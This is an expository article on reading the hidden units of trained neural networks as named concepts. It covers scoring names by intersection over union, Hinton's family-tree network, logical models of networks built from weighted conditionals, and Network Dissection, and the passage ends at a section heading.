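# Reading the hidden units of a trained neural network as named concepts

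## What does it mean to read a hidden unit as a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many small computing elements called units. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A hidden unit's behaviour comes from training, which automatically adjusts the network using examples, and not from a programmer's decision. An observer who inspects the unit after training finds only numbers, with a large output for some inputs and a small one for others.

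People who study trained networks often name hidden units. For example, they might call one unit in an image classifier a wheel detector, and one in a network trained on family relationships the unit for old people. A correct name lets a person follow part of the computation in familiar terms, but a wrong one can do harm. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model that predicts pneumonia. Somebody traces the prediction to a unit labeled "lung opacity", but the unit actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. A doctor who believed the label would trust the prediction for a bad reason.

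### Units, layers and training

A unit computes its output in two steps. It multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias. It then puts the total through a fixed curve φ, the activation function, which commonly keeps the result between 0 and 1:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result y is the unit's activation for that input. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 1 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−total)), a common activation function, turns this into an activation of about 0.73.

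Networks stack their units in layers. The bottom layer holds the input, the layers above it take activations from below as input, and the top layer gives the output. In image networks, a hidden unit is often one channel of a layer. The channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of numbers. As Yan and colleagues note, researchers often pool this map by taking its average or maximum, which gives the unit a single activation for each image.

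Training requires a set of inputs, each paired with a desired output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, measured a network's error as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Their procedure, back-propagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The desired outputs apply only to the top layer. By their definition, a hidden unit is one whose actual or desired state the task does not specify, so the inputs that activate it depend on what lowered the error during training. If the unit stands for something, the trainer did not choose it, so someone has to work out what it is.

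### Ten pictures and three choices

Suppose a hidden unit in an image network has the following activations on ten pictures. The columns on the right show whether each picture fits a candidate name. In the train picture, the platform hides the train's wheels.

| Picture | Activation | Visible wheel | Vehicle | Man-made thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bicycle | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
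| Car | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes |
| Train (wheels hidden) | 0.60 | no | yes | yes |
| Table | 0.45 | no | no | yes |
| Clock | 0.40 | no | no | yes |
| Dog | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| Tree | 0.05 | no | no | no |
| Lake | 0 | no | no | no |
| Face | 0 | no | no | no |

Getting from the column of activations to a name involves three choices. The first is the stimulus set, the finite set of inputs on which the researcher observes the unit (many papers say "probing dataset"). Here it is the ten pictures. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020), which builds logical models out of trained networks, uses the inputs considered so far in training and testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists other common options, such as a special collection of labelled inputs. Whatever the source, inputs outside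 the set do not affect the name.

Activations come in degrees, while a name like "vehicle" either fits a picture or does not. The researcher therefore needs a membership threshold, the activation above which an input counts as an instance of the unit's concept. Giordano and Theseider Dupré count every input with a non-zero activation, and mention 0.5 as an alternative cut-off. The non-zero rule counts eight of the ten pictures, including the dog and the tree, and the 0.5 cut-off counts four. In a simulation, Yan and colleagues instead counted the top 5% of activations. The researcher can change the membership threshold without changing the network. The unit's bias is also a kind of threshold, since it affects how much input the unit needs before its activation rises, but it is set by training and changing it changes the network.

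The label must come from a vocabulary, a list of candidate names, and a person or another model must decide which inputs each name fits. Yan and colleagues treat naming as a search that scores how closely each name's pattern over the stimulus set resembles the unit's, then keeps the name with the highest score. They describe this search for a concept that matches a fixed network as roughly the inverse of training, which searches for a network that matches a fixed concept, given for instance by a set of pictures that people have labelled "cat". The search always returns a name, even when every name on the list fits badly, because there is always a highest score.

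### Scoring a name

The extension of a concept is the set of inputs in the stimulus set that are instances of it. The extension of "visible wheel" is the bus, the bicycle and the car, and the extension of "vehicle" also includes the train. Setting a threshold gives the unit's own concept an extension too. With a threshold of 0.5, that extension is the bus, the bicycle, the car and the train.

Scoring a name means comparing the set A of inputs that activate the unit with the set C of inputs that fit the name.

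- Precision is the share of A that also lies in C. For "visible wheel" it is 3/4 = 0.75, because the train activates the unit and shows no wheel.
- Recall is the share of C that also lies in A. For "man-made thing" it is 4/6, or about 0.67, because the table and the clock stay below the threshold.
- Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 3/4 = 0.75 for "visible wheel", 4/4 = 1 for "vehicle" and 4/6, about 0.67, for "man-made thing".

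Neither precision nor recall alone would have found the best name, because "man-made thing" is too broad but has a precision of 1, and "visible wheel" is too narrow but has a recall of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect precision for this unit and "dog" has perfect recall, but only "pet" has an IoU of 1. This matters in practice because perhaps the most common way to check a name is to show human raters the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the name fits them, which measures only precision.

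Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity, so what they call recall is precision in the sense above, and what they call precision is recall. The same three researchers follow the more usual convention in their later paper on faithfulness and stability.

"Vehicle" is the best label on the ten pictures, but that result depends on the vocabulary, the stimulus set and the threshold, none of which changes what the unit computes. Without "vehicle" in the vocabulary, the best label is "visible wheel", with a respectable-looking score of 0.75. Without the train in the stimulus set, "vehicle" and "visible wheel" tie at 1, since no remaining picture separates them. If the threshold is raised to 0.8, "visible wheel" fits perfectly.

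### Extension and meaning

Even an IoU of 1 shows only that two sets have the same members. Philosophers distinguish a term's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning or intension, the concept it expresses. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine gave the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which perhaps apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. On the standard view, as Bealer sets it out in *Intensional entities* (1998), a term's intension determines its extension. Quine's example shows that the converse fails, yet a person who names a hidden unit from its activations has to infer an intension from an extension.

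For example, "thing with tyres" and "visible wheel" fit exactly the same three of the ten pictures (the bus, the bicycle and the car), so no score on these pictures can distinguish the two names. A picture of a wooden cart would. The X-ray example could arise in the same way if cloudy lungs and the hospital's markings always occur together in the stimulus set, because "lung opacity" and "hospital marking" would then apply to the same images.

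A finite stimulus set also covers only part of a concept's extension, meaning all the things the concept applies to. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) explains that we can define a word like "tree" intensionally, by conditions such as having a stem and growing roots, or define "metro" extensionally, by pointing to all the metro systems on earth. A stimulus set would include only some of those systems.

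One response is to describe when a unit is active without asking what its activity means. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Geoffrey Hinton (1986) proposed specifying the set of people for whom a unit is active, instead of saying that its activity means that a person is old. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and a good division helps to express the regularities of the domain. This let him avoid what he called "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means. He acknowledged that a unit with intermediate levels of activity has borderline cases, and treated clear-cut sets as a useful idealisation.

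### The family-tree network

These remarks were based on a network that Hinton trained on two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. The trees contain 104 facts about twelve relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output the right person or people. For Colin and "has-aunt", for instance, it had to activate the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

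Each person and each relationship had its own input unit. This encoding makes every pair of people equally similar, so it doesn't indicate that two people are both Italian or belong to the same generation. All the information about the input person then had to pass through only six hidden units. Another six handled the relationship, and two further hidden layers, of twelve and six units, led to the 24 output units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, in 1,500 passes, and kept four for testing. He did this twice, with different random starting weights. The network got all four test facts right in one run and three in the other.

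To find out what the six person units had come to do, Hinton drew a chart of the weights that led to them from the 24 people. Since exactly one person is switched on at a time, that person's weight and the bias together fix the hidden unit's activation, so the chart amounts to a table of activations for every possible person. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 followed generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and unit 6 followed the branch of the family. (The branch unit has the number 4 in Hinton's later survey, *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989).)

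Hinton's explanation in the survey is that the network learned these features because they let it store the facts compactly. The father of an Italian is an Italian, and the father of a middle-aged person is an old person, so a few such rules, which he calls micro-inferences, cover much of the two trees. The same reasoning explains why none of the six person units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is a woman no matter whose aunt she is, and the sex of the input person adds nothing. He expected that a relationship such as "spouse" would have changed this. On this account, the concepts that an observer can find in the hidden units depend on what was useful for the training task.

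This example is unusually favourable for reading units as concepts. The stimulus set contains every person the network can receive, so no untested person could contradict a unit's name. The family trees also define nationality, generation and branch exactly. But Hinton named the units by looking at the chart, without a fixed vocabulary or a score, and tested the network on only four facts. Unit 2 is also hard to read as a yes-or-no concept, because a single membership threshold would force three generations into two groups. Hinton had also deliberately made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every change, so that only useful weights stayed large.

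A recent reconstruction, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, divided the features less neatly among the units. Nationality, generation and branch all appeared again, but each showed up in two or three of the six units, and two of the units distinguished both nationality and branch. The reconstruction did not shrink the weights, and it used a different activation function, a different measure of error and slightly different trees, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Only six of its ten runs learned all their training facts. Still, it suggests that training on family trees does not guarantee Hinton's neat assignment of features to units.

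### Two expectations

Naming single units makes most sense if each concept has its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this scheme local and contrasted it with distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. They granted that naming a pattern seems harder than naming a unit. The family-tree network is local for nationality, which has its own hidden unit, and distributed for Colin, who is represented only by a pattern over the hidden units.

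Researchers still disagree about which of these to expect. Freiesleben names Chris Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of one concept per unit, a view they reached after examining many units in image networks. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos are among those who prefer to treat networks as distributed representations. They object that work on concepts in networks relies too much on intuition and too little on testable hypotheses. Freiesleben finds the evidence for single units very weak, partly because he requires more than a matching extension. In his view, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on the concept's instances and removing or manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Precision, recall and IoU are relevant only to the first condition.

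Hinton has called his family-tree network a "little language model" and today's large language models its descendants, according to the trade publication R&D World. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) examined how large language models represent the Kennedy family tree. Gender, which Hinton's person units had ignored, was often the top principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Later components contained some information about generation. A direction is a weighted combination of many units, so gender has a definite place in these networks but not necessarily a unit of its own. Oikarinen and colleagues allow for this by counting anything that assigns a single number to each input as a "unit", including directions. A researcher who names a direction must choose a stimulus set and a vocabulary, just as for a single unit, and also needs a threshold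 if the name is to pick out a definite set of inputs.

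## How does a trained network become a logical model?

Each hidden unit of a trained network defines a set, which contains the inputs from a stimulus set that activate the unit past a membership threshold. In formal logic, a concept name also stands for a set, so each unit's set can serve as the extension of a concept name. Giordano and Theseider Dupré use this to express properties of a network as logical statements that a computer can check, such as "every input that activates this unit also activates that one".

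### From units to concepts

Their language is a description logic, a kind of logic for stating how classes of things relate to each other. An interpretation of the language consists of a domain, which is a set of objects, and an extension for each concept name, which is a subset of the domain. The construction for a trained network has four steps:

1. Every unit k gets a concept name C_k, whether it is an input, hidden or output unit.
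2. The domain is the finite stimulus set.
3. An input belongs to the extension of C_k if unit k's activation for it exceeds the membership threshold, which is zero or, alternatively, 0.5.
4. If unit k is more active for input x than for input x′, then x is a more typical member of C_k than x′.

Names can be combined into larger concepts. C ⊓ D contains the inputs that are in both C and D, C ⊔ D contains those in at least one of them, and ¬C contains those outside C. A concept inclusion C ⊑ D is true if every instance of C is also an instance of D. For example, let C₁ be the concept of the unit from the ten pictures. With a cut-off of 0.5, its instances are the bus, the bicycle, the car and the train. Suppose another unit, with concept C₂, has an activation above 0.5 for these four pictures and the table. Then C₁ ⊑ C₂ is true, and C₂ ⊑ C₁ is false because the table is an instance of C₂ but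 not of C₁.

The non-zero rule works badly for units that use the logistic function. Their activation is always above 0, so every input is an instance of every such unit's concept. All inclusions between these concepts are then true but uninformative. The yes-or-no version of the construction therefore needs a cut-off such as 0.5 for these units.

### Typical members

A single exception makes a concept inclusion false. The train in the ten pictures activates C₁ but shows no wheel, so "every C₁ has a visible wheel" is false, although it holds for three of the four instances of C₁. Everyday generalisations allow exceptions, and people accept that birds fly even though penguins don't. Giordano and Theseider Dupré express such statements with a typicality operator, T. The concept T(C) contains only the typical members of C, which are the instances with the highest activation in the stimulus set.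 T(C) ⊑ D means "typical Cs are Ds", and it can be true when C ⊑ D is false.

The only typical member of C₁ is the bus, with an activation of 0.95. If the language has a concept for visible wheels, perhaps because people labelled the pictures, then "typical C₁s have visible wheels" is true. This statement covers only the inputs that tie for the highest activation, so it is weaker than an ordinary statement about typical birds, which covers most birds. Exact ties between real-valued activations are rare, so the truth of such a statement will often depend on a single input.

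New inputs can also make a typicality statement false or make it true again. "Typical C₁s are vehicles" is true of the ten pictures. It becomes false if someone adds a Ferris wheel with an activation of 0.97, and true again if they then add a racing car at 0.99. A plain inclusion can also become false when an input is added, but further inputs can never make it true again.

The semantics is called multipreference because each concept has its own ranking of the inputs. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) gives the example of two inputs, one the more typical horse and the other the more typical zebra. Separate rankings don't determine what a typical member of a combined concept is, such as a typical employed student. In the yes-or-no version, one input ranks above another overall if it is more typical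 for at least one of the chosen concepts and less typical for none. With many units, few inputs will meet this condition against another input, so a large share of the instances may count as typical.

The same researchers had first applied the idea to self-organising maps, a kind of network that arranges similar inputs close together on a grid. In these maps, the concepts are the categories of the training examples, and distance is used in place of activation. A new input belongs to a category if it is at least as close to the map's representation of that category as the furthest known example, and closer inputs are more typical. The researchers then extended the method to the hidden units of multilayer networks, which, unlike these categories, don't already have names.

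### Degrees of membership

In the graded version, there is no cut-off. The activation of unit k for input x is the degree to which x belongs to C_k, so the bus belongs to C₁ to degree 0.95 and the table to degree 0.45. This requires activations between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, offers several ways to combine degrees. A common choice is:

- the degree of C ⊓ D is the smaller of the two degrees;
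- the degree of C ⊔ D is the larger of the two;
- the degree of ¬C is 1 minus the degree of C.

An inclusion C ⊑ D also has a degree. An input with degree a in C and degree b in D gets the value 1 if a is no larger than b, and b otherwise. The degree of the inclusion is the lowest of these values over the whole stimulus set. Every combined concept now has its own degrees, which also rank its instances, so the overall ranking is no longer necessary.

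The KLM postulates, named after Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, are a standard set of rules for reasoning with "normally". One of them, cautious monotonicity, requires that if typical As are both Bs and Cs, then typical things that are both A and B are Cs. In *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021), Giordano showed that the graded logic satisfies most of the postulates, depending on their formulation and on the rules used to combine degrees.

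Giordano and Theseider Dupré also consider treating an activation as a probability, namely the network's degree of belief that the input is an instance of the concept. If all inputs in the stimulus set are equally likely, the probability of D given C is

Σ min(C(x), D(x)) / Σ C(x),

where both sums run over the stimulus set. This is a graded form of precision. The activations for the ten pictures add up to 4.30, of which 3.30 comes from the four vehicles, so the probability of "vehicle" given the unit is about 0.77. With a cut-off of 0.5 the precision of "vehicle" was 1, because the cut-off removed the weaker responses to the table, the clock, the dog and the tree. The broader name "man-made thing" scores about 0.97.

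### An old wife's husband

Giordano and Theseider Dupré illustrate statements about hidden units with Hinton's family-tree network. One might want to check whether, typically, if Person 1 is old and the relationship is "husband", Person 2 is old too:

T(Old₁ ⊓ Husband) ⊑ Old₂

Here, Old₁ is the concept of a hidden unit that responds to the input person's age, Husband is the concept of an input unit, and Old₂ is the concept of a hidden unit closer to the output. The authors propose this check but do not carry it out, so the activations below are invented. They cover four inputs, each a person and a relationship. Penelope and Christine belong to the oldest generation, and Victoria belongs to the middle one.

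| Input | Old₁ | Husband | Old₁ ⊓ Husband | Old₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penelope, husband | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Christine, husband | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Victoria, husband | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Penelope, daughter | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The input with the highest degree in Old₁ ⊓ Husband is "Penelope, husband", so it is the only typical member. Its degree in Old₂ is 0.90, slightly below 0.95, so the statement holds to degree 0.90. Without the typicality operator, which excludes Victoria, the statement would hold only to degree 0.45, because she is half old and her husband is slightly less old.

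This result can be read in English only because Hinton inspected the weights, which let Giordano and Theseider Dupré write "Old" where their construction supplies only a symbol such as C₂₇. They say that the meaning of hidden units is "usually unknown". In most networks, the corresponding statement would look like T(C₂₇ ⊓ C₃) ⊑ C₄₁. A computer could establish that it holds to degree 0.90, but nobody would know what the symbols meant.

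The construction supplies symbols for hidden units and a way to reason with them, but the symbols' meanings have to come from elsewhere. Renaming C₂₇ "Old" or "Italian" would not change the degree of truth of any statement about it, because truth depends only on the activations. A wrong name would, however, make the English translation of every statement about the unit misleading.

Other researchers avoid the problem by interpreting fewer units. In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) define what it means for a network to encode a given set of logical statements. They attach meaning to the visible units, typically the inputs and outputs, and observe that hidden units often add computational power but "do not themselves represent relevant symbolic information". In such cases, they treat two network states that differ only in their hidden units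 as the same state. This approach is safer, but it doesn't describe what happens between input and output.

### Weights as conditionals

The construction so far uses only activations, so it would work equally well for any device that outputs numbers. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also translate the connection weights into logic, as a list of weighted conditionals.

A weighted conditional is a statement of the form T(C) ⊑ D with a positive or negative number attached. The number expresses how plausible or implausible the property D is for a C. Giordano (2021), in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back*, gives an example with three conditionals about penguins:

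- typical penguins are birds, +100;
- typical penguins fly, −70;
- typical penguins are black, +50.

Something's typicality as a penguin is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the degree to which the thing has that property. Reddy is a bird to degree 1, flies and is not black, so he scores 100 − 70 + 0 = 30. Opus is a bird to degree 0.8, does not fly and is black to degree 0.8, so he scores 80 + 0 + 40 = 120 and should be the more typical penguin. Anything that is a penguin to degree 0 instead scores minus infinity, so that it ranks below every penguin.

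The translation relies on this sum having the same form as the one a unit computes from its inputs. For each connection from unit j to unit k with weight w, the knowledge base (the list of conditionals) contains T(C_k) ⊑ C_j with weight w. The bias counts as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. The conditional runs from k to j, opposite to the flow of activation, because the units that feed unit k in effect represent properties of typical members of C_k, just as blackness is a property of typical penguins.

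The weights only contribute to a ranking of the inputs, so a conditional can have a positive weight and still be false. Suppose a unit receives a weight of +5 from unit A and +6 from unit B, and no input activates both. Its typical member will then be an input that activates B, so "typical members are As" is false despite the +5. A model of the knowledge base, meaning an interpretation that fits it, therefore only has to rank the inputs for each concept in the order of their scores, not make every conditional true.

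That the network's own behaviour is such a model takes only a few steps to prove:

1. The score of input x for concept C_k is W_k(x), the sum of each weight times the degree of x in the corresponding concept C_j.
2. By construction, the degree of x in C_j is the activation of unit j. So W_k(x) is exactly the total that unit k computes before applying its activation function φ.
3. The activation of unit k is therefore φ(W_k(x)).
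4. If φ is strictly increasing, a higher total always gives a higher activation, and a higher activation always comes from a higher total. Ranking the inputs by score and ranking them by activation give the same order.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré call an interpretation coherent if these two orders agree for every concept. The result holds for any stimulus set and any selection of units. If the network has feedback loops, each input must also lead to a stable state. The proof is short because the knowledge base is little more than the weights in another notation. The result is useful because general methods for reasoning about conditionals now apply to the network.

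### Conditions on the activation function

The proof requires a strictly increasing activation function whose values are above 0 and at most 1. The logistic function qualifies, but the hyperbolic tangent, another common choice, does not, because its values range from −1 to 1 and a degree of membership cannot be negative.

A second result covers activation functions with values from 0 to 1 that never decrease but may stay level, such as a step function, which outputs 0 below some total and 1 above it. Many different totals then produce the same activation, so two inputs with different scores can have the same activation. But if one input has a higher activation than another, it also has a higher score. Giordano calls interpretations that meet this weaker condition faithful.

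Many current networks fit these conditions only after some adjustment, or not at all. The rectified linear function, which outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, never decreases but has no upper limit, so it fits only if its activations are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The GELU function, common in language models, dips slightly below 0 before it rises, so it satisfies neither condition.

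### Why the knowledge base does not determine the network

The conditionals record the network's weights but not its activation function. Coherence does not determine the function either, because it constrains only the order of the activations. Replacing the activation function with any other strictly increasing function whose values are above 0 and at most 1 gives a network that also fits the knowledge base.

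Networks that share a knowledge base in this way can differ in which inputs count as typical. In one example, hidden units A and B each connect to their own input with a weight of 2, and both connect to an output unit with a weight of 1. All biases are 0. Picture P has the input values 1 and 0, so the totals for A and B are 2 and 0. Picture Q has the input values 0.5 and 0.5, so both totals are 1.

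With the logistic function, the output unit receives 0.88 + 0.50 = 1.38 for P and 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46 for Q, which makes Q the more typical instance of its concept. If the function is instead 1/(1 + e^(3 − total)), which has the same shape but rises later, the output unit receives 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32 for P and 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 for Q. P is then more typical, even though both networks have the same conditionals with the same weights.

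Giordano and Theseider Dupré point out that whatever follows from the knowledge base under coherence alone is true of all these networks. These conclusions cannot include anything that depends on the particular activation function, such as whether P or Q is more typical.

Giordano's 2021 paper imposes a stronger requirement, φ-coherence. The degree to which x belongs to C_k must equal φ(W_k(x)), where φ is the network's activation function. This fixes the values, not just their order. In a network without feedback loops, the knowledge base and φ together determine every activation once the inputs are given. In a network with loops, the condition picks out the stationary states, in which another round of computation changes nothing. The same equations describe a form of argumentation in which an argument's degree of acceptability depends on the arguments that support or attack it. Units correspond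 to arguments, positive weights to support and negative weights to attack.

### Testing the method on faces

In *Verifying Properties of a MultiLayer Network for the Recognition of Basic Emotions*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2024) applied the method to trained networks. Their photographs came from RAF-DB, a collection of almost 30,000 images labelled with basic emotions or combinations of two. The program OpenFace 2.0 measured the strength of facial action units in each image. These are muscle movements from a standard coding system for facial expressions, not units of the network.

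One network had to distinguish happiness from other emotions using 17 action units. It had hidden layers of 50 and 25 units and used the logistic function throughout. The researchers used 8,835 images and rescaled the measured strengths to resemble the distribution expected from human coders. The trained network reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.831. Its knowledge base contained 2,201 weighted conditionals, which is consistent with one for each of its 2,125 connections and 76 biases.

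The researchers checked two statements, using psychologists' findings about emotions and facial movements as a reference:

- (a) Typical instances of happiness show action unit 1, 6, 12 or 14 to at least degree k/5.
- (b) Typical instances of happiness show action unit 6 or 12 to at least degree k/5.

Action unit 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile. Action unit 1 raises the inner eyebrows, and 14 makes dimples. Statement (b) is the stronger claim because it is true in fewer cases. Degrees ran from 0 to 1 in steps of one fifth because human coders rate each action unit as absent or at one of five levels of intensity.

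Model checking, the simpler of the two methods, builds an interpretation from a set of inputs and tests whether the statement is true in it. The test set had 2,651 cases, of which 390 were typical instances of happiness. So many presumably tied for first place because the scale was coarse. Both statements held for k = 3 and failed for k = 4, so every typical happy face in the test set showed raised cheeks or raised lip corners to at least degree 3/5.

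The other method asks whether a statement is entailed by the knowledge base, meaning that it holds for every possible combination of inputs. With six levels for each of 17 action units, there are about 17 trillion combinations. The researchers used a solver for answer set programming, a technique in which a program states the conditions on a solution and the solver searches for one. They also ran a variant of the experiment without rescaling the inputs. The results for statement (a) were as follows:

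| Required degree | Test set | All combinations, rescaled inputs | All combinations, inputs not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | holds | entailed (minutes) | entailed (minutes) |
| 2/5 | holds | no answer after hours | not entailed (seconds) |
| 3/5 | holds | no answer after hours | not entailed |
| 4/5 | fails | not entailed (seconds) | not entailed |

Some entries follow from others, since a statement that holds at one degree also holds at every lower degree.

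Statement (b) was entailed for k = 1 but not for k = 3. The solver found a counterexample that was not in the test set, a combination of inputs for which happiness is as high as the network can make it while action units 6 and 12 are both below 3/5. It is unclear from the extended abstract whether this result is for the rescaled inputs, but that seems more likely. Without rescaling, statement (a) already fails at 2/5, so the stronger statement (b) would have to fail there too, and its failure at 3/5 would add nothing new.

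The two methods disagree partly because they cover different inputs. Model checking covers faces that occurred in the data and can miss a rare one. Entailment covers every combination of numbers, including some that may not match any possible human face, so a counterexample may be an input that the network would never meet in use. The two tests also define "typical" differently. On the test set, it means the highest degree of happiness among 2,651 cases, while in the entailment test it means the highest degree that any combination can reach.

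Another difference is that the entailment test used an approximation of the network in which each unit could take only six values. Rounding the activations of 75 hidden units could change the output. Running the original network on the counterexample would show whether it holds there too.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether hidden units can be read as named concepts. Both statements concern only action units and happiness, the network's inputs and output, whose meanings were known from the start. The entailment test used the 75 hidden units as concept names but didn't translate them into English. Model checking didn't need the hidden units, so it also works for other kinds of network, while the entailment method is specific to multilayer networks like this one.

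### The cost of entailment

The time model checking takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the interpretation and of the statement. Entailment is much harder, and with a continuous range of degrees it may not be possible to automate fully. Entailment in fuzzy description logics is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every entailment question correctly. Giordano and Theseider Dupré left open whether this also applies to their coherent models.

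A fixed number of levels makes the problem decidable. Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023), in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, determined exactly how hard it then is. To test whether typical Cs are Ds to some degree, their algorithm asks two questions for each level above 0:

- Can any input reach this level in C?
- Can any input be at this level in C and violate the statement about D?

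It then takes the highest level that an input can reach and uses the second answer for that level. Each question belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one may take very long. The questions do not depend on each other, so a computer can work on all of them at once. This places the problem in the class P^NP[log], below the group's earlier upper bound. The researchers also proved that the problem is among the hardest in that class, even when the knowledge base contains only weighted conditionals. A fundamentally faster general method is therefore unlikely.

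The new programs were still a large practical improvement over the previous one, which already struggled with 150 conditionals and 20 yes-or-no inputs. The researchers generated ten networks with random weights at each of four sizes, and asked whether the inputs that most activate the output unit also have a value of at least 0.5 on one of the first two input units. The table gives the share of networks for which the better of two encodings found an answer within 30 minutes.

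| Input units | All units | Connections | Solved with 5 levels | Solved with 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 580 | 90% | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,360 | 60% | 50% |
| 40 | 200 | 9,520 | 70% | 50% |
| 80 | 400 | 38,240 | 60% | 50% |

On the largest networks, the successful runs with five levels took about five minutes on average. Difficulty evidently depends on more than size, since the solver failed on many of the small networks. It is unclear how well these figures carry over to trained networks, whose weights are not random. The happiness network had only 2,125 connections, and two of the questions about it remained unanswered after hours of computation. Current language models have billions of connections, far more than any network in these tests.

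### Work since 2024

*Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2024) extends the logic with operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The extended logic could express how a network behaves over a sequence of states, for example while its weights change during training. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper includes no experiment. It also leaves open for which versions of the logic a computer can decide whether a statement follows. A computer can decide whether a statement is satisfiable if every statement is either true or false and there are finitely many rankings.

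*A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2025) applies weighted conditionals to the solutions of a logic program instead of the inputs of a network. The conditionals rank the solutions, so when there are too many to inspect, a user can ask what is true of the typical ones. Here the concepts have readable names such as "student" and "employee" because a person wrote the program.

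## How is a name found for a unit?

A logical model of a network gives each hidden unit a symbol such as C₂₇ but no meaning. To replace the symbol with a word, researchers search a vocabulary for the word whose extension has the highest intersection over union (IoU) with the unit's extension.

A person can score three names on ten pictures by hand, but thousands of units and names require a large labelled stimulus set and a program to do the scoring. The main methods differ in where the labels come from and in what they allow as a name.

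### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search for unit names in convolutional networks, image networks whose units are channels. They compared each channel's activation map with labelled image regions without first pooling the map, so the extensions are sets of pixels rather than sets of whole images. A good wheel unit therefore has to be active on the wheels of a bus but not on its windows.

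Their stimulus set, Broden, merges five existing image collections, most of them with labels for individual regions. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and eleven colours. It has 63,305 images, according to the team's slides (MIT CSAIL, 2017). A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms, kept only labels with at least ten sample images, and excluded 29 very general words, such as "machine" for "car".

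The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position of its map.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. This is the unit's membership threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
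4. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the labelled pixels of each concept, summed over the whole collection. Images without any labels of the concept's type (no materials, for example) do not count.
5. Give the unit the name with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

The 0.5% cut is deliberately tight because Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that looser cuts favour general names such as colours.

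An IoU of 0.04 is a loose fit. If the unit and the concept each cover n pixels and share s of them, then s/(2n − s) = 0.04 gives s ≈ 0.077n, so about 92% of the unit's active pixels lie outside the concept. The cutoff is still well above chance. If the unit's active pixels were scattered at random over 0.5% of the collection, its expected IoU with any concept would be at most about 0.005.

The misfit arises partly because the maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the last convolutional layer's maps have 14 × 14 positions for a 224 × 224-pixel image, so each position stands for a 16 × 16-pixel block. A unit can therefore be useful despite a low IoU. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a VGG-16 unit whose IoU with "airplane" is only 0.09. On a separate image collection, a threshold on the unit's peak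 activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The network had been trained to classify scenes such as runways and hangars, with no "airplane" label.

### How many units pass, and how many share a name

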